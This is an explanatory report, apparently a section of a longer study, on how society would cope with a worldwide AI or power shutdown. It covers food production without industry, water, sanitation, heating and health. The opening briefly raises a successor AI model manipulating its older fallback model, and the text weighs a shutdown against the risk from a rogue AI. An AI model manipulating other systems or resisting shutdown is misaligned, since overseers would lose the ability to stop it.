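Safe fallback, in which an older model takes over, would make an AI shutdown less disruptive and spare a company from keeping hundreds of idle staff. But the older model has to be capable enough to do the work. After a few years, customers may have built services that only the newer model can run, like the invented power company with more batteries and solar panels than any human team could balance. The older model also has to be trustworthy, and it could share a flaw with its successor or be manipulated by it. It also needs chips, electricity and a network, so it wouldn't help in either of the wider shutdowns.

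Lawmakers have paid less attention to AI developers' customers than to the developers themselves. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) describes three US bills introduced between July and September 2026 to control or stop AI systems, and urges organisations to make their own shutdown plans.

### How much of the dependence is on AI

Ten weeks after the three AI services failed together, several older systems broke down within a few days of each other, with much worse results. A fault in the US aviation regulator's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November 2026, the longest such stop in 25 years, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. A Microsoft failure disrupted email worldwide, and a bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed payments.

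The outages had mundane causes. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the aviation regulator blamed a flood of traffic that destabilised old equipment, and Microsoft blamed a bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity. Investigators found no sign of AI-assisted hacking, but AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations are hurrying to patch the flaws it finds. The director of national intelligence blamed that patching for an outage at the National Security Agency the same week.

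The September outage mostly inconvenienced people, while the November ones grounded aircraft, but all of them lasted only hours. Together with the adoption surveys, this suggests that at the end of 2026 society depends on AI far more for speed and convenience than for survival. It depends on ordinary computing for payments, transport and the flow of goods, and on electricity for almost everything, including computing. Kaczynski's comparison of a shutdown to suicide is therefore badly wrong for AI systems alone. It is closer to the truth for electricity, because a long worldwide shutdown would also take away the fertiliser and machinery that most of the harvest depends on.

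This evidence is incomplete because the surveys count users without testing what would happen if they had to stop, and because some buyers may not know that a product contains an AI model. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations are "cutting out the cross checks" and the stress tests as they push complex systems to run faster and more cheaply. If they also remove the staff and the older software, an AI shutdown could within a few years cause the kind of damage that now takes a network failure. New York's regulators could watch for this by asking utilities when somebody last did the job without AI, for each use of AI on their lists.

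## Growing food without industry

A worldwide power shutdown would hardly affect the harvest if it lasted one night, but one lasting years would cause a loss of industry, meaning a long, widespread failure of electricity and of the fuel, fertiliser, machinery and transport that depend on it. Farmers would still have soil, sunlight and rain, but nobody has ever fed 8 billion people with those alone. Hunger could kill far more people than the first weeks of the blackout, so anyone considering such a shutdown to stop a rogue AI needs an estimate of how much food farmers could grow by hand.

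### What farms take from industry

Nitrogen is probably the hardest input to replace. Plants need it to make protein, but most cannot use the nitrogen gas in the air. Factories combine that gas with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to make ammonia. Fertiliser made from this ammonia supports roughly half of the world's population. Without those factories, farmers would depend on manure and legumes such as beans, peas and clover. Bacteria in the roots of legumes capture nitrogen from the air, and some of it reaches crops grown beside or after the legumes.

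| What industry supplies | What farmers could use instead | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic nitrogen | Manure, composted human waste, legumes | Far less nitrogen for each hectare |
| Phosphorus and potassium | Manure, wood ash | Ash contains plenty of potassium but little phosphorus |
| Diesel tractors and harvesters | Oxen, horses, hand tools | Few trained animals, and a need for many more workers |
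| Pesticides | Hand weeding, crop rotation, natural enemies of pests | Weeds grow fastest when farmers are busiest |
| Bought seed | Seed saved from the last harvest | Seed saved from hybrid maize grows into uneven, weaker crops |
| Electric and diesel pumps | Canals fed by gravity, wells worked by animals | Deep groundwater is out of reach |
| Lorries and refrigeration | Carts, boats, drying | Food moves slowly and more of it spoils |

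Farmers would have some advantages over their ancestors. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) points out that people now understand which nutrients crops need, how to compost human waste more safely and how to control some pests without factory chemicals. Some studies find that organic farms produce only about 25 percent less per hectare than conventional ones. But organic farmers still drive tractors and bring in nutrients from elsewhere, so a farm without industry would probably yield even less.

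### Yields in the first year and afterwards

The most detailed estimate of the damage comes from Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They divided the world's farmland into small squares and collected data for each on the yields of wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, which together provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. They also recorded the climate, the soil, and how much nitrogen, pesticide, irrigation and machinery farmers used. They used a statistical model to estimate how yields vary with each of these farm inputs, and then to estimate yields without them.

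In the first year, farmers would still have stocks to use up. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's tanks hold about 147 million tonnes of diesel, while farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so tractors could run for one more season. Nitrogen fertiliser would fall to about 12 percent of the normal amount, and electric irrigation pumps would stop at once. Farmers would slaughter most of their livestock and keep the animals that could work.

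From the second year, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides would be gone. The only added nitrogen in the model comes from the manure of working cattle, at one animal for every five hectares. Each animal produces about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, or 8 kg per hectare. Farmers now apply about 119 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year, or roughly 75 kg per hectare of the world's cropland.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
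|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans would do well at first because they are legumes and need little fertiliser, but their yields would fall once the tractors stopped. The richest farming regions would lose the most. Average yields in North America would fall by about 30 percent in the first year and 48 percent later, and parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 percent. African yields would fall by only about 26 percent, because many African farmers already use few industrial inputs.

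These estimates are probably too optimistic. The model predicts an Iowa farmer's harvest without fertiliser partly from places where farmers use little fertiliser today, and many of those farmers have hardy local varieties and a lifetime of practice. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable worldwide data on seed, tools or skill, and they expect most of the missing factors to make the losses worse. They also assume that people could still deliver the remaining stocks to farms and make enough hand tools and equipment for working animals. The data have flaws too, since the model implausibly predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent if farmers stopped using pesticides.

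### From the field to the plate

Farmers grow much more than people eat, so halving yields would not necessarily kill half the world's people. *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) estimates total food production at about 3.8 billion tonnes of dry matter a year and human needs at about 1.5 billion. Livestock eat about a third of the grain, and biofuel factories use some of the rest.

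Half of today's production would be 1.9 billion tonnes, which is enough if people eat nearly all of it themselves. But people currently lose about 35 percent of food after harvest, and at that rate only about 1.2 billion tonnes would be left to eat. Without refrigerators, storing grain well could matter as much as growing it.

Cole and colleagues use this surplus to argue that losing industry need not cause mass starvation. They assume that yields would fall by 60 percent, to pre-industrial levels. They calculate that the harvest would still meet 115 percent of human needs if people halved their waste and stopped using edible crops for livestock feed and biofuel. That margin is now smaller, because the world's population has grown by roughly 12 percent since 2016 and pre-industrial yields have not grown with it.

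Even if the world grew enough food in total, countries that import their food could still run short. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) combined the later-year yields with data on which countries sell staple crops to which others. It assumed that each country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its harvest, and found that most countries would lose between 25 and 50 percent of their food imports.

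The real losses would probably be much greater. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of wheat, eats 70 million and exports 30 million, and its harvest then falls by 30 percent. In the model, it would still export 21 million tonnes and leave its own people short. A real government would more likely ban exports and keep all 70 million tonnes. Jehn and colleagues accept that their model leaves out export bans and the loss of fuel for ships, so they describe their result as the minimum change to expect.

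### How many people a hectare could feed

A simple calculation for wheat shows how much depends on the yield. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

1. A hectare produces 1,000 kg of wheat. This is slightly more than the average American field produced in 1860, which was about 800 kg.
2. The farmer keeps 250 kg as seed, because medieval English farmers commonly harvested only about four grains for each one they sowed.
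3. Damp, insects and mice destroy 150 kg. At 15 percent, this is close to the loss that Cole and colleagues assume.
4. The remaining 600 kg contains about 3,300 kilocalories (kcal) per kilogram, or 1.98 million kcal in total.
5. A person needs 2,100 kcal a day, the average that United Nations agencies use to plan emergency rations. That is 766,500 kcal a year, so the hectare feeds about 2.6 people.
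6. If the farmer leaves a third of the land fallow (unplanted, to recover its fertility), the average falls to 1.7 people per hectare.

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, so at this rate it could feed about 2.75 billion people. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed yield and the share of land left fallow.

| Wheat harvested per hectare | People fed per planted hectare | World total, a third fallow | World total, no fallow |
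|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 tonnes | 1.9 | 2.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1 tonne | 2.6 | 2.8 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1.5 tonnes | 4.4 | 4.7 billion | 7.1 billion |
| 2 tonnes | 6.2 | 6.7 billion | 10.0 billion |

The yield of 1.5 tonnes is roughly what Moersdorf and colleagues' model implies for wheat in the later years. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a figure of about 20 people fed by one farmer working four hectares of wheat without machines, or about five people per hectare. That is nearly twice as many as in the one-tonne example.

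The true total could be higher because rice and potatoes usually give more food per hectare than wheat, and warm, wet regions can grow two crops a year. Farmers could also plant legumes instead of leaving land bare. People would get some extra food from fish and from animals grazing on land unsuitable for crops.

The figure could also be lower. Some of today's cropland would produce almost nothing without pumped water, and some of it grows cotton, coffee or rubber. Working animals may need part of the harvest. People who farm by hand need far more than 2,100 kcal a day. The calculation also assumes that food is shared equally, which no society has done.

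This uncertainty affects the decision to shut off the power, which depends on how many people farmers could feed as well as on the danger from the AI. Suppose a shutdown would certainly stop the AI, but everyone the harvest could not feed would die. If farmers could feed 2.75 billion of the world's 8 billion people, a shutdown would save lives on average only if the chance of extinction without it were above about 66 percent. If they could feed 7.1 billion, the threshold would be about 11 percent.

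### Cuba's return to oxen

No country has lost all its industry, but Cuba lost much of its fuel and fertiliser within a few years. Its farms had 70,000 tractors in 1990, up from 9,000 in 1960, according to Horizonte Cubano's *An Examination of Cuba's Non-Sugar Agricultural Sector (1959–1990)*. Most of its farm machinery, fertiliser and pesticides came from the Soviet Union and its allies. Cuba also imported about half its food, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a study of the crisis's effects on health. When the Soviet bloc collapsed and the United States tightened its sanctions, Cuba's foreign trade fell by 80 percent.

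When Soviet oil deliveries became unreliable, Cuba's government replaced 10,000 tractors on livestock and forestry farms with horse carts and oxen, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cuba Idles Tractors Due to Fuel Shortage*. It also started a breeding programme, and many farmers learned to plough with oxen from older neighbours, according to Farm Radio International's *Cuba Parks its Tractors and Returns to Oxen*. The historian David Edgerton, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The legacy of Fidel Castro* (2007), writes that the number of oxen rose from 163,000 in 1990 to 380,000 in the late 1990s and that they replaced 40,000 tractors. That is five or six extra oxen for each tractor, added over most of a decade.

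Cubans went hungry in the meantime. In surveys of two cities, average intake fell from 2,899 kcal a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, according to *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*. Manuel Franco and colleagues (2013) estimated in the medical journal BMJ that adults lost an average of 5.5 kg between 1991 and 1995. Poor diets also contributed to an epidemic of nerve disease that damaged many people's sight. There was no mass starvation, however, and deaths from diabetes and heart disease later fell.

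Cuba's experience shows that a country can expand animal farming quickly when the government organises it. But Cuba still had electricity for part of the day, a working health service, food rationing and imports, none of which a country could count on after a worldwide loss of industry. Cuba's climate also lets farmers grow food all year.

Oxen have not permanently solved Cuba's problem of farming without enough fuel. During another fuel shortage in 2019, the municipality of Los Palacios had 780 pairs of oxen, which an official called insufficient, according to Gulf Today's *Oxen and horses put back to work in Cuba* (2019). In 2025 Cuba grew 111,000 tonnes of rice, just over a third of its 2018 harvest. CiberCuba's *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (2026), from a news site critical of the government, quotes the head of the state farming group as saying, "There is equipment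 but not enough fuel." Brigades now sow and fertilise fields by hand, work that aircraft used to do. Shortages of other farm supplies have also contributed to the decline.

### North Korea's famine

North Korea lost the same supplier, the Soviet Union, at the same time, with much worse results. Its farms used large amounts of fertiliser and relied on electric pumps to irrigate the rice. When cheap Soviet oil and other supplies stopped, fertiliser factories and pumps slowed down, and harvests fell. Severe floods in 1995 and 1996 then destroyed crops and stored grain. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), the political scientist Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland estimate that the famine killed 600,000 to one million people, about 3 to 5 percent of the population.

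Geography explains some of the difference. North Korea is mountainous, and its short growing season usually allows only one main crop. Politics also mattered. Most North Koreans in towns depended on state rations, and when these failed, the government restricted both private trade and travel in search of food. Industrial cities in the north-east suffered especially badly. Cuba, in contrast, legalised farmers' markets in 1994 and encouraged people to grow vegetables in the cities.

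North Korea eventually received large amounts of food aid, and some of its factories, mines and power stations kept running throughout. A worldwide loss of industry could therefore have a higher death toll than North Korea's 3 to 5 percent, because every country would be short of food at once. The North Korean case does show that a government's decisions can turn a shortage into a famine, even when most of the country's farmland is still producing.

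### Oxen, ploughs and people who can use them

The world has enough cattle to pull its ploughs, but too few of them are trained to do it. Cole and colleagues estimate that the world's cropland would need about 216 million draught animals, using a typical pre-industrial figure of one for every 7.4 hectares. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that modern cattle would manage only five hectares each because farmers have not bred them for work, which raises the requirement to 320 million.

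Working Animals International's *Count every one* (2026) estimates that about 200 million animals work today, including donkeys and camels that carry loads instead of pulling ploughs. The number is uncertain because half of the countries in the UN's livestock data reported no official figures between 2020 and 2024. In the mid-1990s, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated at least 250 million. A few years later, draught animals still worked on more than half of the world's cultivated land, according to Wilson's *The environmental ecology of oxen used for draught power* (2003). Most of these animals live in Asia, Africa and Latin America, far from the farms in Europe and North America that would need them most.

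Farmers could make up part of the shortage of pulling power by training some of the world's roughly 1.4 billion cattle, including dairy cows. German farmers used about 2.4 million cows as draught animals in 1934. But a calf takes several years to become a strong working ox, and hungry people might eat the animals before they ploughed a field. To get a harvest in the third year, a government would have to start protecting cattle from slaughter in the first year.

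Each animal also needs a yoke, a plough and a skilled handler. People could make ploughs from wood and the plentiful scrap iron in an industrial country, but few of them are blacksmiths. Cole and colleagues expect that animals could eventually pull harvesting machines, which would let one farmer feed many people, but probably not until several years after the disaster.

If one person can work four hectares, the world needs about 400 million field workers. More people than that already work in farming, but again, many are in the wrong places. The United States has about 155 million hectares of cropland, which would need almost 40 million workers, and a little over two million people work on its farms today. Most of the new workers would never have used a scythe, and such skills are hard to learn from a book.

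Moersdorf and colleagues regard the first year as the critical time to prepare. While tractors still have fuel, people could build ploughs and wagons, train animals and learn new crop rotations. But they would have to start at once, while many still expected the power to come back.

### Moving people to the food

Cole and colleagues also estimated how much food each continent could produce per person at pre-industrial yields, and how many people would have to move for every continent to feed its population.

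| Continent | Food per person per day without industry | Food in storage | People who would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 5,500 kcal | 9.7 months | 400 million arrive |
| South America | 3,300 kcal | 5.0 months | None |
| Europe | 1,300 kcal | 6.9 months | 280 million leave |
| Asia | 2,200 kcal | 3.4 months | None |
| Oceania | 7,400 kcal | 13.2 months | 40 million arrive |
| Africa | 1,800 kcal | 1.7 months | 160 million leave |

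They propose carrying these 440 million people across the oceans in ships converted to wind power. The ships would carry grain back to the crowded continents. They consider only whether this is technically possible and leave the politics, which could easily defeat the plan, to others. Just over one million refugees and migrants crossed the Mediterranean to Europe in 2015, and European governments quarrelled about them for years.

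Such a migration may not be necessary. The figure for Europe is based on the assumption that yields there are seven times their pre-industrial level, so losing industry would cut them by 86 percent. Moersdorf and colleagues predict an average fall of 44 percent in Europe. If yields fell by that much, Europe could still produce about 5,100 kcal per person per day, and nobody would have to leave. Africa's yields would fall least, but it would have less margin for error because it has little food in storage.

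Travel within a country would be easier, but still difficult. Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that trucks could carry one billion people 4,000 km using 18 percent of the world's stored diesel. But farming would need about 76 percent of the diesel in the first year. Together these would use almost all of it, leaving very little for hauling food or running hospital generators. Governments would have to decide whether to use fuel to move people to the farms or food to the cities.

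New arrivals also have to eat until their first harvest. Cole and colleagues estimate that the world has about four months of food in storage, provided people eat almost no meat and waste little. Stocks would be much larger if the power went off just after the main harvest. A shutdown in spring would leave many people hungry before the new crops ripened, however well they farmed.

### Leaves, mushrooms and other emergency foods

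Denkenberger and colleagues studied foods that don't depend on a normal harvest, for an even worse disaster in which soot or dust also blocks much of the sunlight and kills most crops. People would grind and press fresh leaves, then heat the juice until edible solids separate. They could grow mushrooms on the remaining fibre or on logs, and feed other leftovers to rabbits, cattle and chickens.

The world has about 90 billion tonnes of leaves and other non-woody vegetation. If half of it is safe to eat and people extract 5 percent of that half as food, they would get 2.25 billion tonnes, enough to feed everyone for a year and a half. Mushrooms grown on the leftovers and on dead leaves might add another three years' supply.

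Denkenberger and colleagues say their calculations are accurate to within a factor of ten, so the leaves might feed everyone for only about two months. People would also have to identify poisonous species and build thousands of presses while already hungry. If the sun were still shining, emergency foods would be most useful for filling gaps before the first harvest. Cole and colleagues recommend giving people instructions in advance, since a disaster that stopped industry might also stop communication. Providing instructions would cost far less than storing several years of food for everyone.

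### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

Writers on blackouts often repeat the claim that a year without the electricity grid would kill 90 percent of Americans. The figure became well known through a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel by William Forstchen in which an electromagnetic pulse attack destroys the grid and most Americans die. Bartlett asked William Graham, chair of the government's commission on such attacks, whether the novel's death toll was realistic.

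Graham answered that it was "in the correct range". He said the country had no experience of such a loss, but about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy. Later campaigners for protecting the grid presented the figure as the commission's own estimate, although it came from a novelist's scenario, supported by Graham's rough judgement.

Graham underestimates how many people American farmland could feed without industry. In 1900 the United States had 76 million people and exported grain, although its farmers ploughed with horses and mules. The comparison is imperfect because they also had railways and factory-made tools. But even with a low wheat yield of one tonne per hectare and a third of the land fallow, the country's present cropland could feed about 270 million of its roughly 340 million people.

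A much stronger argument for a very high death toll is that most Americans might die before they could start farming. Most of the grain is in inland silos, while tens of millions of people live in coastal cities with only a few days of food in the shops. If trucks and trains stopped completely and no help came from abroad, people in those cities could starve while maize meant for cattle and fuel rotted a thousand kilometres away. Dirty water and disease would kill more people.

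A death toll of 90 percent is conceivable if almost everything fails for a year, but nobody has shown that it is the likely result. American freight trains run mostly on diesel, so they could still move grain if the railways had fuel and their staff could work without the usual signals. Reserving fuel for those trains might save more people in the first winter than supplying ploughs would.

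## Water, shelter, heat and health without industry

Besides food, people would need safe water within days and, in cold countries, a fire by winter. In *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) concluded that nearly everyone could meet their needs for water, heating and transport in the short and medium term after a worldwide loss of electricity. Like the related harvest estimates, this conclusion is about what is technically possible. A town trying to meet these needs would already have most of the materials, but might run short of labour, spare parts and people who knew what to do.

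### Carrying water for 10,000 people

Lambroschini (2025), in *Water in the War in Ukraine*, quotes a water technician from Chernihiv, which Russian troops besieged in spring 2022. Two days after the city lost its electrical installations, the technician was digging a septic tank in the courtyard of an apartment building. The technician said "there was no point in having an apartment" on the sixth floor, which had no light, water, heating or toilet.

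Sphere (2018), a handbook of minimum standards for humanitarian aid, sets a usual minimum of 15 litres of water per person per day. People need 2.5 to 3 litres for drinking and food, 3 to 6 for basic cooking and 2 to 6 for hygiene. In a severe drought, 7.5 litres may be enough for a short time, but people in a middle-income city may need 50 litres to stay healthy.

A town of 10,000 would need 150,000 litres of water a day, or 7,500 trips with a 20-litre can that weighs 20 kg when full. If each trip took half an hour, including the queue, about 470 people would have to carry water for eight hours a day. Handcarts would reduce that number. The UN's health agency, WHO (2020), warns that people collect less water when fetching it takes more than 30 minutes. They would probably cut back on washing first, and washing less spreads disease.

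Sphere allows 500 people for each hand pump. A pump that delivers 17 litres a minute for eight hours can supply about 540 people with 15 litres each. The town would therefore need 20 hand pumps in constant use, plus spares, or 25 open wells with buckets. A simple suction pump can lift water only about seven metres, so deeper wells need a pump with its piston far down the pipe. People can dig or drill wells by hand in soft ground, but doing so in rock is much more difficult.

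Hand pumps also break. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, found that very few of the government-trained pump mechanics in one refugee-hosting area of Uganda were active. They were unpaid and lacked tools, transport and spare parts. A town could avoid some of this trouble by storing seals and pump rods in advance.

A spring above the town would be better than any pump, because gravity would bring the water down. Roofs could also collect rain. Where 600 mm falls in a year, a 100-square-metre roof could supply almost nine people with 15 litres each a day, even if a fifth of the rain were lost. They would need big tanks to last through the dry months.

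Ukraine's waterworks show how much skilled staff can improvise. When fighting cut off the town of Pokrovsk, engineers pumped water from disused coal mines and filtered it. Mykolaiv's water company built a pipeline to the Black Sea within a month, though the salt is corroding the pipes. A plumber in Chernihiv made his own pipe clamps, as he had learned to do during Soviet shortages. But Lambroschini also describes a utility that had only two of its dozen pump handlers left, and whose director feared the shortage of men more than the Russian strikes.

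These repairs relied on fuel, filters and parts from places where industry still worked. Even so, less than 15 percent of Ukraine's water supply had enough generator capacity to run for long without the grid. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) suggests that people would be unlikely to maintain even standby generators for long without industry. Utilities elsewhere have had little research to help them prepare. In *What water supply system research is needed*, van Thienen (2023) found that studies of drinking water had not considered the collapse of society.

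### Making the water safe

Sphere recommends first providing enough water, even of only moderate quality, because people also fall ill when they cannot wash. Households could then treat the few litres they drink. The table's figures show what untrained people usually achieve when treating water at home, and come from WHO's *Guidelines for Drinking-water Quality*. The instructions come from *Household Water Treatment*, by the US public health agency CDC.

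| Method | What people do | Bacteria removed or killed | Viruses | Protozoa (single-celled parasites) | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling | Keep it at a rolling boil for 1 minute, or 3 minutes above about 2,000 metres | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | Uses a lot of fuel |
| Chlorine | Add 2 mg per litre, or 4 mg if the water is cloudy | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9%, but not *Cryptosporidium* | Needs a chemical supply |
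| Sunlight | Leave a clear bottle in strong sun for 6 to 8 hours, or for 2 days under cloud | 99.9% | 99% | 99% | Treats small amounts of clear water |
| Household slow sand filter | Pour it through a bed of fine sand | 90% | 68% | 99% | Lets many viruses through |

None of these methods makes water safe if it contains fuel, toxic chemicals or radioactive material. Treated water can pick up germs again from a dirty cup or hand. Chlorine is the only one of the four that keeps protecting stored water, so clean, covered containers matter more with the other three.

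The percentages are a poor guide to how many people would fall ill. According to CDC's *Preventing Diarrheal Disease in Developing Countries* (2010), chlorine reduced diarrhoea by 22 to 84 percent in different trials, sunlight by 9 to 86 percent and household sand filters by 44 to 47 percent. A method does nothing on the days when people skip it, which WHO considers a major limitation because households seldom use these methods as regularly as good health requires.

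Boiling three litres takes roughly half a kilogram of wood on an open fire. If everyone in the town boiled their drinking water, they would burn five tonnes of wood a day. Chlorine would be much easier. Treating all 150,000 litres at 2 mg per litre would take only 300 grams of chlorine a day, or about 170 kg a year of the powder sold for swimming pools. A town could store several years' supply in a small, dry building, though the powder slowly loses strength and liquid bleach loses it faster.

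A larger slow sand filter could clean the whole town's water without chemicals. Water sinks through the sand at about 10 cm an hour, and a living layer of microbes on top traps and breaks down germs. The town would need a sand bed of about 63 square metres, roughly a quarter of a tennis court, and a second bed to use while workers cleaned the first. WHO reports that such filters in treatment plants remove between 99 and 99.9999 percent of bacteria, depending largely on how well people run them.

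Slow sand filters protected the city of Altona long before it had modern water treatment. In 1892 cholera killed about 8,600 people in neighbouring Hamburg, which drank unfiltered water from the river Elbe. Altona drew water from the same river, downstream of Hamburg's sewers, but filtered it through sand and suffered far less. Altona had steam pumps, so a town without them would need a filter downhill from its water source.

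### Toilets without sewers

A modern toilet uses about six litres per flush. Five flushes a day would take 30 litres, twice a person's entire water ration. Without that water, waste settles in the sewers and blocks them. Many sewers rely on electric pumps to lift sewage out of low ground, and when the pumps stop, sewage can back up into basements and streets. Sewage that reaches a treatment plant that has stopped working flows into the river, perhaps towards the next town's water supply.

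People would have to dig latrines, and a badly placed latrine can contaminate a well. *Sanitation Quality Standards for Emergencies* (2021), by the humanitarian working group FSM TWiG, considers an unlined pit safe if its bottom is more than 1.5 metres above the groundwater and it is at least 30 metres from any water source. The site must not flood and must have room for another pit when the first is full. *Sanitation in Emergencies*, a guide to trench latrines, also recommends placing them downwind where possible and digging a ditch to divert surface water.

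UNHCR's *Excreta Disposal Guidelines* allow 50 people per latrine at first and 20 later, so the town would need 200 latrines quickly and 500 eventually. They should be at least 6 metres from homes, so that people can bear the smell, but no more than 50 metres away, or people won't use them. Twenty people fill about one cubic metre of pit a year. Most villages have room for this, but a city block that houses 500 people would need 25 latrines in a courtyard that may also hold its only well.

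### Heating one room

Houses would still stand after a loss of industry, so few people would need to build new ones. But people would have to repair roofs with salvaged materials, cook without gas or electricity, and keep warm. For the first few nights, they could share beds and wear more clothes. Good sleeping bags can protect people at temperatures as low as −20 °C, but people would also need to keep warm when they were out of bed.

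In *Be clever or be cold*, Jose, Raxworthy and colleagues tested a longer-term solution by turning an electric oven into a wood stove. They stripped off the outer metal and insulation, replaced the door's inner glass with sheet metal, and punched air holes in the bottom. They made a double-walled chimney from scrap corrugated iron and ran it out through a window. They used only hand tools, such as tin snips, pliers and a hammer. The work took ten days, including finding the materials, but they thought two people with everything to hand could finish in a day.

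In the best test, the stove burned about 1.5 kg of pine in two hours and gave the room an average of 2.6 kilowatts of heat. A whole American house in a cold climate needs over 30 kilowatts, so families would have to live in one room, or several families would have to share a house. Jose and colleagues calculated the heat from what escaped up the chimney rather than measuring it in a real room. They ran the stove for less than four hours in total, so nobody knows how long the thin metal would last. They also did not measure indoor smoke or carbon monoxide, which could kill people in their sleep if the chimney leaked.

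By one estimate, the world has about 1.1 billion ovens, enough for nearly half its households, but only about 100 million pairs of tin snips. Neighbours would have to share tools and, as with emergency foods, would need instructions printed in advance.

### Wood for a town and for a city

The many Cambodian households that cook with firewood use an average of 5.77 kg a day each, according to *Cambodia* (2024) from MECS, a research programme on cooking. That is about 2.1 tonnes a year, or nearly half a tonne per person. A converted oven running for 12 hours a day through a five-month winter would burn another 1.3 tonnes per household. Including wood for boiling drinking water, each person would need almost one tonne a year in a cold country and about two-thirds of that in a warm one.

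A temperate forest under good management grows roughly two tonnes of dry wood per hectare each year. If people cut no more than this, the comparison between a town and a city looks like this:

| Place in a cold country | Wood needed each year | Forest needed | Farthest wood, if a third of the land is forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town of 10,000 | 10,000 tonnes | 50 square km | 7 km away |
| City of 1 million | 1 million tonnes | 5,000 square km | 70 km away |

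An ox cart might cover 70 km in three days, and farmers would want the oxen for ploughing. Only cities with a suitable river could float logs in, as cities used to.

Dry wood would run short before trees did. People could cut old trees for years before woodland became scarce, but freshly cut logs burn badly and smoke heavily, and most need six months or more to dry. People who lost their heating in November would be burning furniture, fences and pallets by January.

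Jose and colleagues estimate that the converted ovens would burn 0.67 billion tonnes of wood a year, compared with current world production of about 2 billion tonnes, and call the increase "likely manageable". But they assume each oven runs for only a tenth of the year, and leave out cooking. If everyone cooked as Cambodia's firewood users do, cooking alone would burn about 3.7 billion tonnes of wood a year. Efficient stoves might halve that, and people could also burn straw and dung. Smoke from household fires already kills around three million people a year, and many more families would breathe it.

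### City and countryside, warm and cold

A large city would have trouble getting water long before it ran out of wood. Lambroschini reports that Kharkiv gets 80 percent of its water from a source 140 km away. A village with a few wells could still get drinking water when a city that size could not. Cities that rely on desalinated seawater, such as those on the Persian Gulf, would be worst off because they have so little other fresh water.

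Poor people might adapt faster than their richer neighbours in some places. Gamos' *Impact of the withdrawal of modern energy on urban poor* studied towns in Moldova, Kyrgyzstan and Albania where people could no longer afford or obtain the energy they were used to. The poorest relied more on fuels other than electricity, so rises in its price affected them less. In all three countries the worst effects were likely to be on health, because people heated, washed and cooked less.

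Warm regions would need less firewood, and sunlight would disinfect water faster there. But they would also have more malaria and other insect-borne diseases, and no factories would be making nets or insecticide. Hard winters kill mosquitoes, but they also freeze pumps, crowd people into smoky rooms and can kill people who run out of fuel.

### How many children used to die

In preindustrial societies, about half of all children died before the end of puberty. Our World in Data reports that in the mid-18th century, 40 percent of Swedish children died before age 15, as did about 45 percent in France and half in Bavaria. In *Collections* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux writes that even the richest aristocrats could buy little that would protect their children.

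Before industry, life expectancy at birth was usually about 30 years, but that doesn't mean people grew old at 30. If half of a population dies at an average age of 3 and the rest at an average age of 57, the average for everyone is 30. Worldwide, life expectancy is now about 73, and only about 4 percent of children die before they are 15.

A return to the old child death rates would add greatly to the death toll of a worldwide power shutdown. About 130 million babies are born each year. If 40 percent of them died in childhood, as in 18th-century Sweden, each year's births would lead to about 47 million more child deaths than now. If 25 percent died, the figure would be 27 million. People would probably have fewer babies, but over a decade the total could still reach hundreds of millions. An estimate that covered only the first winter would miss most of these deaths.

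### What knowledge could save

People without industry would know far more than people in the 18th century did, and some of the most useful knowledge takes almost no equipment to use.

- **Hygiene:** In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among the mothers fell from about 11 percent in 1846 to just over 1 percent in 1848. People can make soap from fat and wood ash.
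- **Oral rehydration:** Diarrhoea kills mainly by drying out the body. A litre of clean water with six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt replaces what is lost. During a cholera outbreak among Bangladeshi refugees in 1971, doctors who had run short of drips used a similar mixture, and deaths fell from about 30 percent of patients to under 4 percent.
- **Clean births:** A birth attendant can wash her hands, cut the cord with a boiled blade and keep the baby warm against the mother's skin. She cannot replace a safe caesarean or a blood transfusion.

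Smallpox was one of the main killers of children until a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it in the 1970s. A loss of power alone would not bring it back, even if everyone forgot how it was eradicated.

Life expectancy in England rose from about 40 years in 1850 to about 60 in 1930, before doctors had penicillin, which gives a rough idea of what medicine can do without antibiotics. But the English also had more food, piped water, sewers and coal, so this is better evidence about life without modern drugs than about life without industry. People without industry would still know that they should wash, but that knowledge is of limited use when a can of water takes an hour to fetch. Child mortality would probably settle somewhere between today's level and the 18th century's, though nobody can say where with much confidence.

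### Medicines that need factories

People who rely on complex medical products would die at very different times after a loss of industry.

| Treatment | What it needs | When its loss would begin to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis, which cleans the blood when the kidneys fail | Electricity, sterile filters and over 100 litres of purified water per session | Within days, and for most patients within a few weeks |
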